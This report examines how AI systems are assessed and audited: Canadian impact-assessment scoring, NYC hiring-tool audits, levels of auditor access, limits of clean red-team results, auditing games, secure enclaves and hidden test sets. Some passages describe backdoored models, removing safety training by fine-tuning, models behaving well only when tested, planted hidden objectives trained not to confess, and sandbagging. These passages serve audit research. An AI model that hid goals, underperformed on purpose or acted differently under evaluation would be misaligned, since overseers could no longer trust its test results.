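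The agency could also reach Level II through the risk questions. The official guide tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If the agency is unsure about two questions and loses three points on each, its raw score falls to 82, or 49%, which is Level II. Even a single answer could be enough, because the question about the type of decision carries up to eight points.

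At Level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision, so the agency could let the system refuse claims without a case officer. The agency also no longer needs approval from the head of the department. A department that reports enough other safeguards can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision, which is one of the most important safeguards.

The deduction never moves a system by more than one level, but it affects many systems near the boundaries. A system with a raw score of up to about 58% can fall from Level III to Level II, and one with a raw score of up to about 88% can fall from Level IV to Level III. Rewarding mitigation makes sense because it encourages departments to add safeguards early, but the sudden jump at 80% is harder to justify. If the deduction grew gradually with the mitigation score, the agency would gain almost nothing by raising that score from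 60 points to 62.

### Who checks the Canadian answers

From Level II upwards, the outside reviewer's first task is to compare the department's answers with the available documents and confirm the level. If the answers look wrong, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before it starts using the system.

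Such a review is a real but limited check. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, though reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest. The Government of Canada's guide calls for access to the model only "where possible", and reviewers need not reproduce the department's results. A reviewer of the benefits system could confirm that the agency had tested for bias without discovering that the test was badly designed.

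Global Affairs Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* is a published example of one department checking another's assessment. The foreign ministry's data scientists reviewed a system that the immigration department uses to identify routine work permit applications that can pass the eligibility check automatically. Their task included validating the immigration department's assessment and identifying the remaining risks. Using another department's experts avoids a commercial fee, although both departments work for the same government.

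Systems at Level I get no outside review. Suppose a system has a raw score of 46, or 27%, which is Level II. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 39.1, or 23%, which is Level I, so nobody outside the department has to look at it. If the department had overstated its safeguards, that mistake would have both lowered the level and removed the reviewer who might have caught it.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports that a system for sorting employment insurance work scored 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire. That put the system at Level I, so it needed no peer review, public notice or analysis of how it might affect different groups of people. The low score may well be right, but the rules did not require anyone else to confirm it.

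Critics have also faulted the questions in these assessments. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. It found little discussion of why the tool might cause harm, and criticised subjective yes-or-no questions that left no room to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. For example, a benefits official who sees a six-week delay as routine could honestly answer no to that question, while a family behind with the rent would answer yes.

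That question remained in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the AIA tool*, a draft from November 2024, but the draft also included questions about how departments would avoid creating barriers for vulnerable people and what would happen if they did not use the system. In the Government of Canada's earlier *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which does not represent its official view, Treasury Board staff listed the reasons for automation, peer review and the timing of publication among the problems to address.

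These criticisms concern the design of the form and do not show how often departments give wrong answers. Measuring that would require reassessing a random sample of systems, including those at Level I.

### Assessments without a score

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some private organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The private organisations include those that provide public services and those that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment form does not assign points. Chiara and Galli (2024) discuss this duty alongside two older ones in EU law, the data protection impact assessment and the assessment of systemic risks by large online platforms.

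The benefits agency would have to describe:

- how its staff will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what specific harm it could do to them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template. As a public body, it would also put a summary in the EU database.

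The agency's duties do not depend on a score, so it could not avoid one by gaining two points. It could also explain that women in shelters move often and might be flagged for moving. But the authority would have no quick way to rank thousands of written assessments by risk. The Act does not require it to approve them, so an agency could accurately describe the danger of a six-week delay and still start using the system. For a benefits system, these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

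Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have even more freedom, because they largely decide what counts as too much risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the model meets those criteria.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk. New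 York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will set safety and reporting requirements for frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026).

Developers' freedom to set their own thresholds makes these reports hard to compare. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at breaking into a hospital network by 15 percentage points. One developer has promised stronger safeguards for any rise above 10 points, and another for any rise above 20. Only the first would have to strengthen its safeguards, and if it did, both would have kept their promises. A regulator could use the reports to catch a developer that broke its own rules, but it would need its own standard to judge whether those rules were strict enough.

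### New York City's hiring law

New York City provides the best evidence on what happens when somebody checks such documents. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. However, each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its software.

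The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 90 of 300 women, or 30%, and 180 of 400 men, or 45%. The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. A ratio of 0.67 would fail the 80% rule from American employment practice, but the employer can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking the local law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit. The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected most disabled applicants could have a perfect ratio for every group tested.

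#### Few employers published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18, or about 5%. A missing audit does not prove a breach, because the employer may not use an automated hiring tool or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses.

Employers can easily decide that New York City's AI hiring law does not cover their software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gave the software's score a weight of 30% and the interview 35% could conclude that it needed no audit. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers on the study, said employers had "almost unlimited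 discretion" over whether the law covered them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). An earlier proposal would have covered most such tools.

A later count was also low. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit among them. The law had therefore produced little information about the country's largest employers. The 2% figure does not show how many companies broke the law, because some of the others may not use covered tools or may not hire in New York.

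#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper.

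The 17 possible violations were unproven, and some companies may have had more than one. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that helps employers with such audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

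They also explain that the 32 companies came to the city's attention through publications from Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which listed them as having posted audits. The review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and it does not estimate how many others should have posted an audit but did not.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those other companies, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had also made little use of its own enforcement workbook or of the city's technology experts.

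The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to search for violations beyond those that people complained about, to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate all 17 possible violations. The department seems unlikely to learn of widespread non-compliance if it does not look for it.

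New York City also relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a separate Comptroller's report on these tools. The city had started a process for assessing risks, but partly on a "consultative or voluntary basis". It still had no complete inventory, although it pointed out that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools.

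### Do the forms change anything?

Defenders of risk assessments argue that the assessments help before any regulator reads them. Canada's departments complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes into use. If the benefits agency had to explain early on where its data came from, it might notice the misleading "irregular" label and correct it before paying anyone to train the system.

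This is plausible but hard to confirm from outside, because departments only have to publish the final version of the assessment. If they also published the first version, researchers could see which answers changed and ask whether the design had changed or only the wording.

In New York, some employers stopped using hiring tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). So a duty to test and publish can change behaviour without much threat of a fine. It is less clear whether applicants benefited, because an employer that drops a biased tool may go back to human recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

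The other argument for these forms is that they create a record. If the benefits agency writes that its system treats ethnic groups alike, and an auditor later finds false positive rates of 5% and 15% for two of them, the agency cannot claim it was never asked about this. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 possible violations only because companies had published something the staff could check.

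Critics reply that a record does little good if the organisation decides whether it has to create one and the authority seldom reads it carefully. New York's experience supports both points. It is weaker evidence about Canada, where departments are part of the government that wrote the rules and face different pressures from private employers. A department is more likely to underrate a system because it is short of time or wants to launch on schedule than because it fears a fine of up to $1,500 a day. No comparable count of errors in Canadian assessments shows how often this happens.

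Several changes would make the answers easier to trust.

Canadian departments must be ready to provide documents on request. They could instead be required to attach these documents to every answer that lowers their score. The benefits agency would then have to submit its table of error rates with its statement that it had tested for bias, and readers would see the threefold gap. Questions a department can't answer could also receive the highest score until it finds out the answer, so that not knowing would no longer lower the score.

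An authority can check a random sample of forms instead of verifying every one. If one in ten Level I assessments should have been rated higher, a sample of 30 of them would have a 96% chance of including at least one such error. The sample has to include the organisations most likely to escape attention. In Canada these are the departments with systems at Level I, and in New York they are the employers that have posted nothing.

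Regulators can compare a public register of AI systems with the assessments they have received to find systems that have none. New York could also require an employer that uses hiring software without an audit to file a short statement explaining why the law does not apply. Officials could then examine and challenge the employer's reason, which they can't do when an audit is simply missing.

All of these checks need staff. The New York City Council has required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of city agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. Route Fifty reports that by September the city had set aside money for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

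## How much access to an AI system does an audit need?

An official who doubts an organisation's written account of its system has to examine the system, and what she can establish depends on how much access the developer gives her. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew when they wrote, developers of the leading models had given outside auditors only black-box access and a few documents.

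| Access | What the auditor can do | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | The system wrongly flags 15% of honest minority applicants | Why it does so; whether an untried input causes something worse |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | The chatbot refused, but a harmful answer was almost as likely | Anything in the parts that stay hidden |
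| White-box | Read and change the model's parameters, trace its computations, retrain it | Even after retraining to stop it refusing, the model gave no usable instructions for a nerve agent | Where the training data came from; what the developer knew |
| Documents, data and staff | Read code, training data and internal test results, and question the people responsible | The developer knew about the fault before release | How the system behaves now |

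Black-box access is enough for many audits. In the benefits example, the auditor only had to run 10,000 old claims through the system and count the errors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out its advantages: the same method works on any kind of model, the developer reveals less, and the auditor sees what the system does.

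Black-box testing is much less useful for finding rare faults. Suppose someone has tampered with a chatbot so that it leaks customer records whenever a message contains a certain eight-character code. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are 2.8 trillion possible codes, and an auditor trying a thousand a second would need about 89 years to test them all. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that black-box methods are unreliable for finding such backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

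White-box access gives an auditor better ways to search for failures. With the model's parameters, she can calculate which slight changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. This works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. There are also methods for text, some of which produce strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of trying. Black-box testers can use some of these results. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on openly available models, which testers then tried on the closed ones.

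The auditor can also retrain the model. A small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safety training of a large language model, so an auditor who wants to know what a chatbot could reveal about nerve agents can remove its refusals and ask again.

An auditor with white-box access can examine an AI system's internal workings as well as its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor can also train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program can't do this, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though the program may simply be bad at guessing.

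None of this would have revealed the mislabelled data in the benefits example, because an auditor could learn how the agency had used the label "irregular" only from records or staff. Documents also save time, because finding the right settings for retraining a model can take weeks and the developer already has them.

Authors label these levels differently. Casper and colleagues count retraining as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts retraining on the tester's own data as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having the logs, instructions and records of a system in use, but not the model's parameters. A company that uses someone else's model typically has this kind of access, while an outside regulator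 called in after an incident typically starts with less. If a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in March and the supplier changed the model in April, a regulator who questions the chatbot in May is testing a different system, so she needs the hospital's logs.

### What a run of clean tests proves

A tester who puts 3,000 questions to a chatbot and gets no harmful answers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on such questions is below about 0.1%. If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of such questions, the chance of 3,000 harmless answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. In general, after *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

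The tester learns little about rarer failures from 3,000 questions. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 questions would get through this test without a failure 74% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 would do so 97% of the time. If a chatbot answers a million questions a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% still means almost 1,000 harmful answers daily. To support a claim that the rate is under one in a million, the tester would need three million questions without a failure.

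Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, should change someone's mind. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If someone is unsure whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on a test of that size should cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it should cut the odds by only 23%. Kaur compared eight test suites with this standard and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

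A tester can learn more from one attack that reliably distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones than from many ordinary prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. A single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. A tester would learn nothing from an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, however high its success rate. This strengthens the case for white-box access if it makes possible attacks that better distinguish the two.

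The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 300 questions and rephrases each one ten times, the 3,000 answers may carry little more information than 300 would, and 300 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. The problem is worse if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them, because all 3,000 answers may then reflect one decision.

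The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose all 3,000 test questions were in English, but 5% of users' questions are in other languages and 4% of those get harmful answers. Even if the chatbot never fails in English, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the limit the test seemed to establish. The assumption does not hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for inputs that produce harmful answers.

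Developers don't always publish enough information for a reader to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google result allowed between five and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. A reader can't use any of these counts directly as *n* in the formula. Nor can a reader calculate a limit from a reported 0% without the number of trials, and the 0% may be a small figure rounded down.

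### Does deeper access uncover hidden behaviour?

Researchers use auditing games to study how much access an audit needs. In these games, one group plants a secret behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) drew on that work to build a set of 56 models, which lets researchers compare audit tools.

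Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

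The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the target model continued each as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the agent read the results. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but the rate was about 34% with or without them on models trained from example conversations. One white-box tool, which pushed the target model's internal activity towards patterns associated with honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%.

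This seriously challenges the view that auditors mainly need to see inside the model. It is weaker evidence against white-box access in general, because the white-box tools only read or adjusted the model's internal activity. None retrained the model or used its parameters to search for attacks, two of the main reasons Casper and colleagues give for wanting deeper access. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence it had, so a more capable auditor might get more from the same tools.

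The best black-box tools also needed more access than customers get. An ordinary chat window doesn't let the user switch off the chat format or write the first words of the model's answer. A regulator can ask a developer for these controls without asking for the model's parameters, and in this experiment they helped more than access to the internals did. However, the gains came mostly from models trained on documents and largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit.

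Planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also uses auditing games, warns that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will find natural ones, and that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model.

Games with human auditors are usually much smaller, which makes them better for discovering how an audit can fail than for measuring how often it does. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform. It had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such auditors would succeed. If a team caught seven out of ten, its true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%, and another team might do much better or worse. If each team gets a different level of access and there is only one team at each level,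 nobody can tell whether a team did better because of its access or its skill.

### Examining a secret model without taking a copy

A developer may let auditors inspect its model closely but refuse to hand over a file that anyone could copy. There are three ways around this.

**Supervised access** is the simplest option. The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's premises, uses its machines and signs a confidentiality agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The auditor can run any white-box test and gets direct evidence about the model she is given. However, she can't be sure that customers use the same model, and the developer may be able to watch her tests. Supervised access mainly requires time from skilled people on both sides.

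The auditor can also do some of this work remotely, by sending in programs that run on the model and return only their results. OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 was an early, narrow example. The developer has to check the results before releasing them, since some that look harmless would let a clever auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

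**Secure hardware** can hide the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. A test takes five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into the enclave and signs it. This is called attestation.
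3. The developer and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
4. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

If everything works, the auditor knows which program ran and that the developer didn't see the questions. But both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips.

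The first trial across two organisations took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how staff from Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

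A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, the nonprofit where Miles Brundage works, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the model's parameters and that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

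The trial reduced the testers' dependence on Google's word, but the technical report in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that they still had to take some things on trust. Google's model used some proprietary code that was too hard to replace in time, so not all of the code was open to inspection. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

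The enclave slows a suitable chip by less than 5%, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues think that legal agreements and code review now take more effort. The trial used a model that fits on a single chip, but the largest models would need a secure cluster of many chips. The trial protected the test questions, which matters for contamination, but it gave the testers only the model's answers, so they learned no more about the inside of the model than other black-box testers do.

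*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also links an audit to later use of the model. The enclave that runs the audit publishes a signed record tying the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. A customer who later queries the model in another enclave can check that the answer came from the audited model. This would stop a supplier from testing one version and selling another.

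The prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares ordinary processors with graphics chips and leaves out the added cost of the enclave. The researchers expect a version on suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

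The US government has not reported a trial of its own, but in March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI when the model, the data or the test must stay secret. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes planned research and does not name a model or test.

**Cryptographic proofs** let an auditor verify a result mathematically instead of trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer calculates the model's score on it and proves that the committed parameters give that score. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning the auditor can check it without learning anything else about the parameters. Developers can use related methods to prove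 claims about training data.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover only the benchmarked operations, on passages of 512 tokens, and the largest commercial models have a trillion parameters or more. None of the trials described above used such proofs.

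A valid proof or attestation shows that a test ran, but it doesn't show that the test was a good one. A supplier could test its system on 200 easy questions in an enclave and get a perfect score with a genuine signature. Someone independent still has to choose the questions and decide what score is good enough.

### The developers' case against deep access

Developers worry most that someone will steal the model's parameters. Anyone who copies them gets a model the developer spent heavily to train, and can remove its safeguards. Every auditor with access is one more person a spy could bribe or hack.

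Casper and colleagues reply that employees already have such access and may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because competitors keep trying to hire them. That is true, but auditors still add to the risk, though perhaps only slightly. If each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 4.9% with 500 employees, and adding ten equally careful auditors raises it to 5.0%. A badly secured copy on an auditor's own computer would be far more dangerous, which is a good reason to use supervised access or an enclave.

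Developers also want to protect their code and methods. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's argument holds for the benefits system's error rates, which an auditor could find by running claims through the system but not by reading its code. It doesn't extend to questions about why a system fails or what its developer knew. The AI Act allows national authorities to access source code only as a last resort.

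Developers can also use technical methods to show only part of their code. In the method Trask and colleagues describe, a developer can black out sensitive passages, and software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. The auditor then knows, without reading all the code, that it can't leak her questions. The 2026 trial couldn't do this completely because Google's code was proprietary.

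Cost is the hardest objection to answer in general, because it depends on the system. Engineers have to prepare the model and lawyers have to agree terms, and a small supplier has few of either. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to the risk and to the level of assurance the audit is meant to give. On that principle, the benefits supplier would run the auditor's test claims through its system and hand over its labelling records, but the auditor wouldn't need to study the model's parameters. A developer that says its frontier model can't help build a weapon would have to provide a version without safeguards and let the auditor retrain it.

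Audits can benefit developers too. Casper and colleagues point out that white-box tests help locate the cause of a fault, which makes it easier to repair. A good score is also more valuable to a developer that could not have seen the test questions.

For now, most developers decide how much access to give. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but elsewhere it usually depends on private contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Casper and colleagues want every audit to disclose its access and methods, because readers otherwise can't tell how much confidence to place in an audit that finds no problems.

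## Who should hold the test data?

An auditor's findings depend on the cases she tests a model on, however much access she has to it, and somebody has to keep those cases. If a government publishes its test data, anyone can repeat the test, look for mistakes in the answer key and argue that the questions test the wrong things. Developers can also train on the data, and then the test measures memory. Keeping the data secret makes this harder, but outsiders must then trust the keeper to have chosen sensible questions and marked the answers correctly. If 3% of the answers in a secret key are wrong, a perfect system will score 97%, and nobody outside can find out why.

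### How test data leak

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers train chatbots on text from the web, where a published test soon turns up along with forum posts discussing the answers. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the questions in a 1,000-question test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 200. It will get those 200 right and 560 of the other 800, for a score of 76%. The developer can search the training data for the test questions and delete them, but will probably miss some that people have translated or reworded.

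Private records can cause the same problem. If the benefits auditor drew her 10,000 test claims from the same five years as the supplier's training data, the system may have been trained on many of them, and its error rates would then be lower than on new claims. She should use claims that arrived after the supplier finished collecting its training data.

A sequestered dataset is a test dataset that developers cannot see. A tester runs the developers' systems on it and reports the scores. This prevents ordinary contamination, but each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a developer who collects enough scores can exploit that information.

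Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 worthless models. Each picks its answers at random but always gives the same answer to the same question. The developer reverses the answers of every model that scores below 50%, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%, and then combines all 100 into one model that takes a majority vote. The combined model will score about 60% on the hidden test and 50% on new questions. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, its expected score on the hidden test is about Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 400 submissions it reaches 69%.

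Honest developers do a milder form of this when they submit many versions of a model and keep the best. If 20 versions would each get 80% of such questions right in the long run, and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will get about 82% on this test by chance.

The tester can limit how often each developer submits, or report scores less precisely. If scores were rounded to the nearest five points, the random models above would be reported as 50% about nine times in ten, and the developer would learn very little. But a buyer could not distinguish two good models that differed by two points. Replacing the questions regularly avoids that trade-off but requires writing new ones.

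### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a general service for testing AI models on hidden data. Its road map (NIST, 2026) divides participants into data providers and model providers. Data providers supply a dataset nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and they learn how well leading models do on their own problem. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others on the same data. NIST runs the models on data their developers have never seen.

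NIST publishes the results for every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, so a developer cannot take the test and then hide a bad score. The service began with three image-based tasks and results for one openly available model from autumn 2025. The trial counts come from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the scores from its *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Trials | Score (95% confidence interval) |
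|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Whether a measurement of a tiny electronic device shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome curation | Whether all the genetic variants listed for a region are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety events | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

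On the genome task, the model's average error rate was slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin, and with 10,000 trials this is unlikely to be bad luck. It also did badly on quantum dots. If NIST averages the squared error over the three possible states, a program that always gave each state a one-third chance would score 0.22 or better without looking at the image. The public safety score weights false alarms and missed events differently, so 0.069 does not mean that 6.9% of answers were wrong. The top of its interval is more than three times the bottom, which makes it hard to tell whether another model with a similar score is better or worse.

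NIST plans four phases. It will start with very few outside tests and models, then add more kinds of task, then accept large numbers of tests and models, and finally keep expanding as needs change. It eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated process. The road map gives no dates because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part.

AITE is voluntary, and it measures performance, not compliance with the law. Its performance results are also narrow for now. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks, and adds that a result is not an endorsement. A regulator could still use the same arrangement if someone supplied a dataset built around a legal duty. In the benefits example, the agency could be the data provider, and its 10,000 investigated claims could be the hidden test. The published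 result would be a false positive rate for each ethnic group.

The arrangement also relies on the data providers to keep the answers secret. A provider that also built models, or sold its data to someone who did, could reveal them without NIST noticing.

### Face recognition: the longest-running example

NIST has tested face recognition software in much the same way for over two decades. Developers send it compiled programs, which NIST can run without seeing how they work. *NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the programs as mostly prototypes from commercial suppliers and lists their accuracy next to the developers' names. Testing is free and open to all. According to NIST, a round published in 2014 searched a database of 1.6 million people, and a later round used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. By 2020 the agency was updating its results about once a month.

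In these tests the software searches a large collection of photographs for a particular face. It can miss someone who is there, or return a photograph of someone else, which is called a false positive. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that false positive rates in NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences could differ between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

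Overall accuracy has kept improving since then. In July 2024 one of the best programs, from the Japanese company NEC, missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest round. It reported first place in every test on police mugshots, including a search among 12 million people, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Companies pick the results that flatter them, and overall figures can hide a large gap between groups.

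NIST also tests whatever the developer chooses to send, which may not be what a customer uses. British police provide an example.

### The British police test and its delayed publication

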